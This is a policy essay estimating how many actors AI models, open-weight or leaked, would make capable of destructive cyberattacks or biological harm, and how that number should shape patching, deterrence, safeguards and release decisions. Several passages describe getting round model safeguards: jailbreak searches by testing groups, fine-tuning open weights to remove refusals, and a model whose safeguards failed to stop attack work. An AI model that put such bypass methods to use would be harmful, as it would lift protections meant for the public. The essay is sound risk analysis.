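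The lag may be longer for difficult attacks. AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a simulated company network. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. An attacker using K3 would typically have to carry out the second half of the attack without it. K3 was also well behind the American models at developing exploits. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work.

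The best models are also still improving. On 1 December 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built, as KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports. If open models continue to trail the best models by the same interval, they would reach a similar ability between April and July 2027.

### What still limits people with the weights

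Someone who has the weights still needs enough hardware to run them. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, according to the news site Forkast. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 18 of them just to hold the weights. If each cost $3 an hour, renting all 18 for three months would cost about $117,000. That is far more than the $10,000 budget of an OC2 operation, but affordable for an OC3 group with $1 million.

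Paying by use is much cheaper. Moonshot's service charges $3 per million tokens (short pieces of text) going into K3 and $15 per million coming out, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. An attacker could buy more than 600 million tokens of output for $10,000. Other companies can also run an open-weight model for customers, so an attacker banned by one service might still get access through another. Any of these companies could notice what the attacker was doing, but few individuals can afford to avoid that risk by running the model privately.

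Improvements in small models are weakening even this limit. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) examined test results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to average 35% on a set of general tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. If the size needed for a given level of hacking ability fell at the same rate, a model as good as K3 would need about 140 gigabytes a year later, which would fit on two H100s. This extrapolation is speculative because the models in that dataset were much weaker than K3 and the tests covered subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge.

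Hardware is hardly a barrier to simpler crimes. Puri simulated the computing needed for disinformation campaigns, phishing, voice-cloning fraud and fake images, using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Ten older data-centre chips, available second-hand for a few thousand dollars in total, would have been enough for even the most demanding campaigns. The simulation did not test whether such small models would do the job well enough to succeed. But it suggests that access to chips limits the number of people who could run a large fraud with AI much less than it limits the number who could develop exploits.

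Harder work still takes skill. Even in the 25% scenario, three-quarters of professional hackers fail after three months of full-time effort with an unrestricted model. Someone has to set the model up, choose what to attack, notice when the model is wrong and finish what it can't do. Anyone who can do all this was usually a reasonably good hacker already. The need for skill will protect less against beginners as models get better at working alone.

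The most ambitious operations also need organisation. *Modelling large-scale cyber attacks from advanced AI systems with Advanced Persistent Threats*, written during a 2023 fellowship, estimated that an attack by a state-backed group on a high-value target takes at least 10,000 hours of skilled work, usually by tens or hundreds of people. For the SolarWinds compromise, it assumed 200 people working 40 hours a week for eight weeks, or 64,000 hours. One person would need about five years to do 10,000 hours of work, but a hundred AI agents working at human speed could do it in 100 hours. That would help only if the agents were as capable as the people they replaced. The attacker would still need servers around the world, and no model provides state resources such as legal protection and human spies.

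These limits affect different factors in the count. An open-weight release brings the share of actors with access close to 1 for groups that can afford the hardware, but perhaps not for individuals who want to work in private. Limits on skill and organisation reduce the share of those actors who could do the harm. Multiplying the 25% by a separate discount for lack of skill would count the lack of skill twice, because the scenario already includes everyone who tried and failed.

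### The evidence from 2026

Moonshot tried to limit the effect of its next release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing material about cyberattacks from the model's training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot hadn't set out to teach its models to hack, and that they learned to do so from security material in the general training data and from security tasks later in training. Moonshot removed both but kept ordinary coding tasks. It then gave the model three attempts at each exploit in a set targeting recently disclosed flaws in real software.

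| Model | Share of exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

These scores, reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), show that the cuts had a real but modest effect. The released version failed twice as often as the uncut one, but it still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. The tasks were easier than developing an elite exploit from nothing, because the model received the software's source code and a hint about a flaw that was already public. A score of 81% therefore doesn't mean that most users could make an elite exploit.

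The number of capable actors depends on the strongest open model available, because attackers can choose whichever one suits them best. Moonshot's stated aim in cutting K3.1 Pro's hacking ability was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The cuts served that aim, since K3.1 Pro would otherwise have scored higher than DeepSeek's model, which is also open. But they would do little to reduce the number of capable actors while DeepSeek's model was available. People can also modify open weights, so a skilled user might be able to train some of the missing ability back in.

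There is direct evidence that attackers use open models. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that the agency attributed lower costs for attackers largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to models. The report doesn't separate the effect of open models from that of resold access, so it isn't clear how much of the rise would have happened without open models.

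A rise in attacks also doesn't have to mean more attackers. If 1,000 attackers each went from two attacks a month to three, attacks would increase by half without anyone new joining. The NCSC's description fits this explanation fairly well, since it said that the weaknesses attackers were exploiting weren't new and that the AI agents' tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC likewise expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient, with little change in their goals. Some of the attackers may still be beginners who couldn't have managed a basic intrusion alone, but they would add to the number of people who can do minor harm, not the number who could build a destructive worm.

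Other evidence also suggests that the number of highly capable attackers had not yet jumped. Mandiant did not consider the breaches of 2025 to be the direct result of AI, although models became much better at developing exploits only after that year. In early November 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were fixing far more flaws than before, including more than a thousand in one month in the Linux operating system. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws.

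### One thief or a public leak

If someone steals a model's weights and doesn't share them, the theft adds at most one capable actor. If the thief is a leading state, it probably adds none, because such a state can almost certainly develop elite exploits already. A state with weaker cyber capabilities or a criminal group would gain more. The count leaves out much of the danger, because a leading state could use a stolen model to run more operations at once without becoming more capable by this definition.

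A public leak could add hundreds or thousands of actors, and a stolen model that starts out in private hands could easily become public. The Shadow Brokers sold or leaked their stolen tools in stages during 2016 and 2017, and the Russian hackers behind NotPetya may have had some of them two months before the public did. A state would have good reason to keep a stolen model to itself, because publishing it would help its rivals. A criminal group might prefer to sell copies, which each buyer could then resell or publish.

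A developer that doesn't know its model was stolen has no reason to prepare for the thief's use of it. In 2017 the NSA knew what the Shadow Brokers had, so it could warn Microsoft before the exploits became public. A developer that discovered a theft could similarly use its own copy of the model to look for security flaws that the thief might find.

A leaked model might also reach fewer people at first than an open-weight release of the same model. Companies can legally offer an open-weight model to paying customers, but reputable companies would presumably refuse to run a stolen model. Most users would then have to buy or rent the hardware themselves. For a model as large as K3, that would favour criminal groups over individuals, at least until someone produced a smaller version.

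How much a leak adds also depends on what people can already download. If open models are six months behind, a leak gives attackers new abilities about six months early. The increase would last longer if open models fell further behind, which could happen if more developers followed Moonshot in removing dangerous material or if governments restricted releases. In October 2026, China proposed export controls that would ban AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that find software flaws, though AsiaOne reports that the proposal is a draft still open for comment.

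## How many capable actors would use the capability for mass harm?

A leaked model could make thousands of people capable of a serious attack without any attack happening, because most of them would not want to hurt anybody. But one attack can do enormous damage, so the important figure is often the chance that at least one of them tries, which depends on willingness as well as skill.

### The chance that at least one acts

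If N capable actors each have a chance p of attacking in a given year and decide independently, the chance that at least one attacks is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, because (1 − p)ᴺ is the chance that none of them attacks. If p is one in a thousand, the chance of an attack is 1% for 10 actors, about 10% for 100, 63% for 1,000 and almost 100% for 10,000. While N × p is well below one, doubling the number of actors roughly doubles the chance of an attack. Beyond that point, extra actors mainly increase the average number of attacks, which is ten a year for 10,000 actors.

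The philosopher Toby Ord applied this reasoning to biotechnology in an interview. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad, 2023) quotes the interview as part of a critique. Ord argues that as the technology spreads, the pool of people who can use it grows thousands or millions of times larger and might include someone who wants a worldwide catastrophe. Adding people can't make an attack less likely, but how much it raises the probability depends on who they are. A million newcomers who each had a one-in-a-billion chance of attacking would raise it by only 0.1 percentage points.

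The formula also assumes actors decide independently, and they often don't. A war or a political movement can make many of them more willing at once. Suppose nobody is willing to attack in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth a crisis raises p to one in a hundred. p still averages one in a thousand. With 1,000 actors, though, the yearly chance of at least one attack is 10% instead of 63%, and a crisis year brings about ten attacks. With ten actors, the chance stays at about 1%, so dependence matters most when there are many actors.

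Not knowing p has a similar effect. If p is equally likely to be one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, the chance that at least one of 1,000 actors attacks is either 63% or 1%, which averages 32%. Putting the average p into the formula would give 40%.

A successful attack might also make later ones more likely by inspiring copycats, or less likely by pushing defenders to fix the weakness it used. Neither effect changes the chance of a first attack, which is why Halstead and Righetti estimate only the first major worm in a year.

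### Who would release a destructive worm?

The GovAI survey asked how likely it was that at least one actor in each class would release a data-damaging worm within a year if it could. These are the median responses, alongside the authors' own estimates.

| Class | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TA1: hobbyist hackers | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| TA2: individual professionals | 85% | 85% | 99% |
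| TA3: criminal groups and similar organisations | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| TA4: lesser cyber states | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| TA5: leading cyber states | 3% | 35% | 5% |

Only four experts answered these questions, and opinions varied widely within both groups. Halstead and Righetti have high confidence in their own estimates for the first two classes but low confidence in those for the other three.

Less skilled classes seem more willing to attack largely because they are so much bigger. By the formula, a 99% chance that at least one of a million hobbyists would attack in a given year means that about one in 200,000 would. The paper's 3% for five leading states means a chance of about one in 160 for each state. By these figures, a leading state is more than a thousand times as likely to release a worm as a hobbyist who could do so.

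The evidence about individuals comes mainly from 1998 to 2005, when hobbyists and lone professionals launched four to nine worms with destructive aims, or roughly one a year. Some wanted to cause widespread damage, while others seem to have wanted to prove their skill. Most of the early worms clogged networks or disabled security software without destroying data. Only four of the 17 major worms in the dataset damaged data, and two of those were WannaCry and NotPetya. The record is therefore stronger evidence that individuals will cause disruption than that they will deliberately destroy data. Still, if a million hobbyists had the capability, it would take only a very small share of them to cause mass harm.

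Criminal groups have more to lose. The group behind Conficker abandoned its worm because it had attracted too much attention. Russia rarely prosecutes cybercriminals, but it arrested members of DarkSide after their attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, caused a diplomatic incident. Another group, BlackMatter, avoided certain kinds of victim for the same reason. Worms are especially risky because they can spread to computers in the country that shelters their makers. They are also an awkward way to make money, since negotiating with thousands of small victims takes more work than with a few rich ones.

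On the other hand, TA3 also includes terrorist organisations, which may care less about the consequences. No terrorist group is known to have launched a major worm, and Halstead and Righetti think one would plausibly have claimed credit if it had. But they are unsure whether any had the ability to launch one.

States worry about retaliation and about damage to themselves and their allies. Russia aimed NotPetya at Ukraine, but it also hurt Russian companies, and Russia hasn't released a worm since. North Korea has few computers exposed to the internet, so it has less to fear, although a worm could hit China, its main trading partner. North Korea can also raise more money through targeted theft than through a worm. The WannaCry payment addresses received only about $250,000, while a targeted theft from one cryptocurrency exchange brought in up to $1.5 billion.

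War could change these calculations for several states at once. Halstead and Righetti cite forecasts that put the yearly chance of war between leading cyber states at 0.4% to 4%. They assume that such a war would have a 20% to 50% chance of leading to a destructive worm, so the yearly chance of a worm from such a war is 0.1% to 2%. Their estimate leaves out wars in which only one side is a leading cyber state, such as Russia's war against Ukraine, which produced NotPetya.

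Opinions about the middle classes of actors differ so much partly because of their size. If between one in 10,000 and one in 100 actors are willing to attack, the chance of an attack is close to 100% with a million hobbyists and at most 5% with five leading states. With 500 criminal groups, it runs from 5% to 99%, so people who disagree moderately about how reckless criminals are will give very different answers for TA3.

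The superforecasters' 90% estimate would require about one group in 40 to be willing if there are 100 groups, or one in 430 if there are 1,000. The paper's 4% estimate would require about one in 2,500 or one in 25,000, respectively. The paper reaches 4% partly by arguing that the lower classes have 10 to 100 times as many members, so the risk from TA3 should be smaller by the same factor. But by the paper's own class sizes, hobbyists and professionals outnumber TA3 actors by at least a thousand to one, so this argument would support an even lower estimate.

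The historical record also supports a low figure for TA3. Halstead and Righetti think some criminal groups were very likely capable of such worms from 1998 to 2008, yet none is known to have launched one that it expected to cause nationwide destruction. If the chance of such an attack had been 60% a year, as the experts' median suggests, eleven years without one would have been almost impossible. The risk could be higher now because there may have been far fewer groups then, but 90% is hard to believe.

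These disagreements matter a great deal for the overall risk. The chance that a class attacks is the chance that it is capable multiplied by the chance that it is willing. The chance that any class attacks is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

where each p is now the chance for a whole class. Without further help from AI, the medians imply a yearly chance of about 4% according to the authors, 39% according to the experts and 26% according to the superforecasters. The experts' figure looks too high. If it were right, there would have been only about a 5% chance of getting through the six years from 2018 to 2023 without such a worm, and the dataset contains none.

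If a model made every TA3 group capable, the authors' figure would rise only to about 8%, but the superforecasters' would rise to 92%. If it made every individual professional capable, even the authors' figure would be about 86%.

### What can quiet years prove?

There is much less evidence about people who might use biological weapons to kill on a huge scale, because almost nobody has tried. A long period without an attack does put a limit on the risk. If the chance of an attack is r each year, the chance of n quiet years in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so the upper 95% limit is

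r ≈ 3/n

Fifty years without an attack would put the upper limit on the attack rate at 6% a year, or one attack every 17 years. The true rate could be far lower, but we couldn't tell from that record alone.

Halstead and Righetti use a tighter limit for states, about 1/n. They assume that North Korea could have launched a major worm from 1998 to 2009, note that it didn't, and give an upper bound of 8% a year. But even at 8% a year, the chance of twelve years without one would be more than one in three. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 25%. Leading states carried out no broadly destructive attacks in 26 years, so the rule gives about 12% for those attacks instead of their 4%.

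The rule fails when the number of capable actors changes. Suppose only ten people were capable of an attack throughout the fifty quiet years. That makes 500 person-years, so the upper limit on each person's chance of attacking is 3/500, or 0.6% a year. If a new AI model then made 1,000 people capable, the limit for the whole group would be six attacks a year, which offers no reassurance. If 1,000 people had been capable all along, the limit for each would be 0.006% a year, and another 1,000 like them would raise the overall limit only from 6% to 12%. The quiet years are therefore more reassuring if many people could have attacked but chose not to.

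### Inferring hidden plots from those that come to light

Police stop some attacks before they happen, so plots can be evidence of willingness even when few attacks are completed. Counts of suspects are harder to use. In 2007 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, was monitoring about 2,000 people it believed were supporting al-Qaeda. *Terror Queues* (Kaplan, 2010) points out that this number depended partly on how many agents MI5 had.

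Edward Kaplan, an operations researcher at Yale, tried to correct for this with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. In his model, plots are the customers and undercover agents are the servers. The plots are hidden, and the plotters carry out their attack unless an agent finds them first.

The simplest version needs only the number of successful attacks and the time it takes to prepare one. Kaplan illustrates it with suicide bombings in Israel from 2000 to 2007, when about 19 a year succeeded and the authorities stopped another 66. If preparing an attack takes three months, the average number of undetected plots under way is

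19 attacks a year × 0.25 years = 4.75 plots

The three-month figure is an assumption, and doubling it would double the answer. Kaplan presents the case only as an illustration because the real data are secret.

The full model also uses the number of busy agents to estimate how many plots are undetected. In an invented example, terrorists begin 100 plots a year, each of which would take a year to carry out, and 30 agents look for them. On average, 40 plots are undetected and 15 agents are each following a plot they have found. For every two extra busy agents, there is probably about one more undetected plot. False leads weaken this signal. In the Israeli illustration, Kaplan assumed that only a tenth of the plots agents investigated were real, and each extra busy team then indicated only about a fifth of a real plot.

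Kaplan (2012), in *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, applied the same logic to real cases. He found 35 jihadi plots against Americans that ended in an arrest or an attack between September 2001 and June 2011. For 30 of them, court records and news reports gave enough information to estimate when the plot began. The average length was 270 days, or 0.74 years, so

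3.06 plots a year × 0.74 years = 2.26 plots under way at any time

The 95% interval runs from 1.42 to 3.6. Including the other five plots raises the estimate to 2.64.

Of the 35 plots, 28 (80%) ended in arrests. IIASA's article *Modeling terrorism* (2014) reports that doubling the number of FBI agents would raise the detection rate only from 80% to 89%. Doubling the agents roughly doubles the odds of detection, from 4:1 to 8:1, so each further increase raises the detection rate by less.

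Kaplan's count could be too high as a measure of the threat, because some plots might not have existed without the police. *Can Terrorists be Scared Straight?* (Mueller and Stewart, 2015) argues that police operatives infiltrated plots and often did much to create or facilitate them. The count is also too low as a measure of willingness, because it leaves out plots that fizzled out. Someone who gave up because the work was too hard was willing but not capable, and a better AI model might make them capable.

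The queueing model also assumes that the rate of new plots is steady. Kaplan simulated a sudden rise from 100 to 150 plots a year. After a year there were about 65 undetected plots on average, but an agency using the model would have estimated 56. Such an agency would be slow to notice if a new AI model suddenly encouraged more people to try. The method also gives an estimate of zero for any weapon that nobody has been caught planning to use.

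### How many people have the biological training?

The best-known estimates of how many people could carry out a biological attack are by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In testimony to Congress, Esvelt (2021), in *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction*, began with the two million people who had earned doctorates in relevant fields over 30 years. He assumed that one in twenty had suitable laboratory training and that one in twenty of those were skilled enough to produce a virus:

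2,000,000 × 1/20 × 1/20 = 5,000

He added that there might be a similar number of capable technicians and students, which would double the total to 10,000. He gave no data for either one-in-twenty share. The number of capable doctorate holders would be 20,000 if both shares were one in ten, and 800 if both were one in fifty.

Esvelt's later report, *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), gave a more cautious figure. It estimated that more than 1,000 people would be able to make a pandemic virus once somebody had identified one. Esvelt also forecast that tens of thousands would have access to the necessary information within a decade. All these estimates depend on somebody first identifying such a virus. In 2021 he thought that nobody yet had a credible weapon of this kind.

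Critics say such counts leave out too much. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that the evidence at the time didn't support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. It recommends studying the whole chain of steps, including access to materials and laboratories as well as skills. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, which draws on practitioners' views, similarly argues that public discussion underplays the obstacles that make successful biological weapons so rare. Its own estimate of how many people have access to suitable facilities is also rough.

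Each extra requirement reduces the count. If only one in ten of Esvelt's 5,000 could get everything else they needed without anyone noticing, 500 would remain. But the requirements are correlated, because people with the right skills often already work in laboratories. Esvelt presumed that many of them had laboratory access.

None of these figures accounts for whether capable people would be willing to cause mass harm. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and related fields a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. That rarity is reassuring if many of these graduates could have carried out a mass-casualty attack. If Esvelt is right that nobody had a suitable virus, it mainly shows that people lacked the means. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that people who want to destroy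 humanity are more common than most of us might think.

Training and the desire to kill may also rarely occur in the same person. Transformer notes that the average American mass shooter has no particular expertise. If an AI model mainly helped trained biologists, the people it made capable of mass harm would probably have had other chances to do harm and not taken them. If it helped complete beginners, the people it made capable might include more who wanted to kill.

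### A trial with novices

The best evidence on beginners is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, up to 156 hours over eight weeks to complete tasks representing the work of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a random half could also use the best AI models of mid-2025, with the usual safety filters turned off.

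The models made no significant difference to how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

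People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and those with AI became less convinced over time that AI was helping them.

For the core tasks together, AI multiplied the novices' success rate by an estimated 1.3, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. If 10,000 similar novices had the same laboratory and the same amount of time, about 660 would succeed without AI and roughly 450 to 1,550 would succeed with it. Few novices have such a laboratory, so this is not an estimate of how many capable people exist. The participants also had good reason to keep trying, because the study was legal and they didn't have to hide what they were doing. The larger uncertainty is about newer models, which are much more capable than those of mid-2025 and might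 help novices more.

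## What does the number imply for policy?

A government can threaten, sanction or bargain with a dozen known attackers, but not with thousands of unknown ones. Which protections are worth paying for therefore depends partly on the number of capable actors. Estimates so far range from about a dozen to more than ten thousand, and the two ends of that range would justify different protections.

### Policies for a few actors and for many

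Deterrence, sanctions and arrests work only if investigators can identify who carried out an attack and the attacker has something to lose. Most states and some criminal groups meet both conditions. If only a handful of actors are capable of serious misuse, a developer can also design its security around the methods of particular intelligence services.

Preventing the theft of model weights matters most when few actors could seriously misuse a model and theft would let many more do so. Keeping the weights secret matters much less once an equally good model is public. Participants at panels organised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) discussed weight theft as a geopolitical risk, partly because a broad range of actors could adapt a stolen model.

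If there were thousands of capable actors, governments couldn't identify most of them before they attacked. Safeguards, delayed release, patching and resilience work without anyone knowing who the attackers are. A software fix, for example, works against both teenagers and intelligence services. Fixes are also more urgent when there are many attackers, because a few might never attack a particular unpatched computer, while thousands probably would.

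Patching has become faster. Between 2008 and 2014, half of users took around 100 days to install a fix. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90% of fixes for widely used software now reach computers within two weeks to three months. During the 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange, an email server program, owners had patched 80% of servers after ten days and more than 92% after 23 days, but the attacks made patching unusually urgent.

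Attackers have sped up too. Anthropic's Claude Mythos wrote demonstration exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, the first within 31 minutes of the fix's release. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* argues that patching flaws weeks or months after disclosure is too slow to counter AI agents that carry out thousands of actions in a row. That is a good reason to patch faster, but even a late fix protects a computer from any attacker who hasn't reached it yet.

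Some attacks will succeed anyway, so organisations also need backups and ways to keep working without their computers. Those with old software and few security staff are the most exposed. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) focuses on these organisations and warns that AI could do the work of human attackers, whose shortage now limits the number of attacks.

Even when there are many attackers, enforcement can sometimes focus on a supplier they share. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) describes a sudden drop in phishing after March 2023, which an industry group attributed to the closure of Freenom's free domain name programme. Arresting phishers one by one could hardly have reduced phishing so quickly. Enforcement might similarly focus on companies that rent out computing power or resell access to models, at least to stop attackers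 who can't afford their own hardware.

### Where the switch lies

Suppose a government can put pressure on K of the N capable actors, which prevents a share r of those K actors' attacks. A general measure, such as faster patching, would prevent a share s of everyone's attacks. If all the actors are equally dangerous, pressure prevents more attacks than the general measure when

N < r × K / s

For example, if pressure prevents 80% of attacks by the 50 actors it reaches, and the general measure prevents 40% of all attacks, the general measure prevents more attacks once there are more than 0.8 × 50 / 0.4 = 100 actors. If the government could reach 200 actors, this threshold would be 400. These values are invented, but no government could plausibly keep up effective pressure on thousands of groups and individuals, so the threshold is probably between several dozen and several hundred actors.

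The number of actors able to build a destructive worm seems low enough that a policy aimed at known parties is defensible for now, but such a policy might fail completely if an elite exploit became public. Without a leak, the estimates from Halstead and Righetti and their survey run from 6 to 198 actors. After one, they would run from 16 to about 18,000.

A simple headcount can exaggerate the change, because some actors are much more likely to attack than others. By the paper's estimates of willingness to attack, 10,000 capable hobbyists would launch only about as many worms as eight leading states. But there are only five leading states, so the hobbyists would still launch more worms than all of them combined, and deterrence would affect almost none of the hobbyists.

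Planners who don't know the number can compare the two possible mistakes. Preparing for many attackers when there are only a few wastes money and keeps useful tools from honest users, while preparing for a few when there are many leaves most of the danger in place. Patching and backups help whether attackers are few or many, so they are the safest choices. A long delay in releasing a model has greater drawbacks and makes sense mainly if the release would make many more people capable of serious misuse.

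### From actors to expected harm

Murray and colleagues, who led SaferAI's work on ransomware groups, combine the number of actors with three other factors:

expected annual harm = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose ten groups each make 20 attempts a year, 10% of the attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million of damage. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If AI doubled the number of groups and raised the success rate to 15%, the expected harm would triple to $60 million.

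The researchers compare logarithms to divide such an increase between the factors. In this example, the extra groups account for log 2 / log 3, or 63%, and the higher success rate for the other 37%. A government could act on any of the four factors. Halving the damage from each attack would prevent as much harm as halving the number of groups, so the choice depends on which is cheaper.

This multiplication works well for ransomware, because each new group tends to bring new victims. It works less well for worms, since several worms that used the same flaw would infect many of the same computers. For worms, the chance that at least one actor attacks is more informative than the average number of attacks.

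Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. In seven of them, the AI available in late 2025 raised the expected harm. The factor that contributed most varied between attacks, but it was never the number of attempts per actor. One reason they gave was that attackers who make more attempts need more infrastructure and are more likely to attract police attention.

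However, human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the others, the researchers used a language model playing five invented experts. When both estimated the ransomware case, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. So the result that no single factor dominates comes largely from a method that may underestimate how many attackers AI would add.

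Improving one factor can also achieve little if something else is holding attackers back. ChatGPT made it easy to write a convincing email, yet the FBI recorded no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023, the first full year after its release. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest that writing emails was not what limited phishing. They also accept that criminals might have been slow to adopt the technology, in which case reports could still have risen later.

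### Is it worth multiplying guesses?

One objection to this kind of calculation is that the product of several guesses is still a guess. Experts could instead estimate the total harm directly and allow for effects that multiplying four fixed factors leaves out. For example, more criminals might join in if attacks became profitable, and companies might spend more on security as their losses grew.

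Murray and colleagues argue that publishing explicit numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree. Suppose two experts both expect $100 million of damage a year, but one expects a thousand criminals to cause $100,000 each and the other expects ten groups to cause $10 million each. Asking only about the total would hide the disagreement that matters most for policy, since the first expert should favour better protection for everyone and the second should favour pursuing the ten groups.

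The nine cybersecurity experts in the study disagreed far more about AI's effect on quantities (the number of actors, the number of attempts and the damage) than about probabilities. Their estimates of these quantities also varied more for more capable AI. Part of the difference between quantities and probabilities is arithmetic, because a probability of 50% can at most double, whereas the number of actors could rise tenfold. Still, the disagreement suggests that better evidence on the number of actors would be useful. That evidence alone would not settle the total, because all four factors contributed about equally to its uncertainty.

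Both kinds of question can produce unreasonable answers. One of the nine experts gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure for attackers without it, apparently because they overlooked the starting value. When asked directly about total yearly damage from worms without better AI, the median expert said about $15 billion and the median superforecaster $10 billion. Halstead and Righetti, who asked the question, find these figures implausible because the historical average is nearer $1 billion. It therefore seems best to ask both kinds, using the direct answers to check the total and the separate factors to choose between policies.

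### Guarded models and a head start for defenders

Halstead and Righetti's survey also compared three ways of releasing a model that lets a quarter of professional hackers develop elite exploits. The first was an open-weight release without safeguards. In the second, companies kept the weights private, trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and tried to block jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round the refusals. In the third, vetted defenders had the unrestricted model for four months while everyone else used the guarded version, and then the weights became public.

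The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought a worm causing more than $10 billion of damage would be less likely under either alternative than under an immediate open release. But individual estimates differed widely, and some respondents expected only a small effect. With so few respondents, the medians are better evidence that the alternatives would reduce the risk than of how much they would reduce it.

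Respondents expected safeguards to stop mainly hobbyists and individual professionals. The safeguards described in the survey help explain why. Five testers working for a week would not find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many topics, but ten testers working for two months would. A ten-person criminal group at OC3 could therefore carry out the search, but a lone hacker usually couldn't. The group might then share its jailbreak, although the companies in the scenario aimed to fix any new one within two weeks.

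The value of safeguards depends on who would become capable of serious misuse without them. Safeguards could stop most of these people if a model would mainly help thousands of individuals, but would achieve much less if it would mainly help a few dozen states and criminal groups. Respondents also worried that a sophisticated group could steal the weights, remove the refusals and sell exploits as a service, which would give less skilled people the same capability despite the safeguards.

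The guarded scenario also assumed that no open-weight model was meaningfully better than Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024. Much stronger open models were available by late 2026, so the survey's answers probably overstate what one company's safeguards could achieve now. Attackers can switch to an open model once it is good enough. Partly for this reason, Halstead and Righetti suggest that developers setting danger thresholds should consider only the harm expected in the first 6 to 12 months after release.

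Several respondents doubted that a four-month head start would be enough. Software makers took an average of 52 days to fix serious flaws reported by Google's Project Zero team in 2021. If 90% of users then installed the fix within two weeks, defenders would have about 54 days to find a flaw and still protect those users by the release date. If installation took three months, protection would come about three weeks too late even for a flaw found on the first day. AI may help developers write fixes faster, but it does less to get people to install them.

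Anthropic tried a version of early access with Project Glasswing, which initially limited Mythos to roughly 150 vetted organisations. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the American think tank IAPS, calls this differential access. One company can't control how long the head start lasts. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* notes that OpenAI released a model with nearly the same scores as Mythos on hacking tests within weeks of the Mythos announcement. It also puts Chinese models three to seven months behind American ones.

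Delaying a model's release can still be valuable. Halstead and Righetti estimate that a model meeting their threshold would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in expected worm damage. A four-month delay that only postponed this damage would save about $0.3 billion to $3.3 billion, which has to be weighed against what honest users lose by waiting. The saving would be close to zero if another developer was about to publish an equally capable model.

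### The argument over open release

The case for open release is that defenders need powerful models as much as attackers do. Anyone who maintains software could use one to find and fix flaws, including people a company would overlook when drawing up a list of vetted defenders. Security researchers already publish tools that attackers can also use, such as Metasploit, a popular kit for testing exploits. If attackers can already download an equally good model, another release adds little risk.

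The case against releasing a model's weights is that the developer can't take them back. It can fix a jailbreak in a model it hosts, but not in copies on other people's computers. Users can also train an open model to stop refusing requests. Once someone shares the result, others don't need the skill to do it themselves.

Halstead and Righetti expect better exploit-finding models to raise the risk of worms during the first two weeks to three months, while users are still installing fixes. After 6 to 12 months, defenders might start to benefit as companies replace old software with versions that AI has checked before release. The longer-term effect is unclear because it depends partly on how many flaws remain to be found.

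The danger in the early period depends on how many people the release makes newly capable. Halstead and Righetti give the example of a model that helps leading states find exploits but also helps defenders fix flaws. If those states have almost no wish to release a worm, the fixes could reduce the overall risk even though attacking has become relatively easier, and the argument for openness is then strong.

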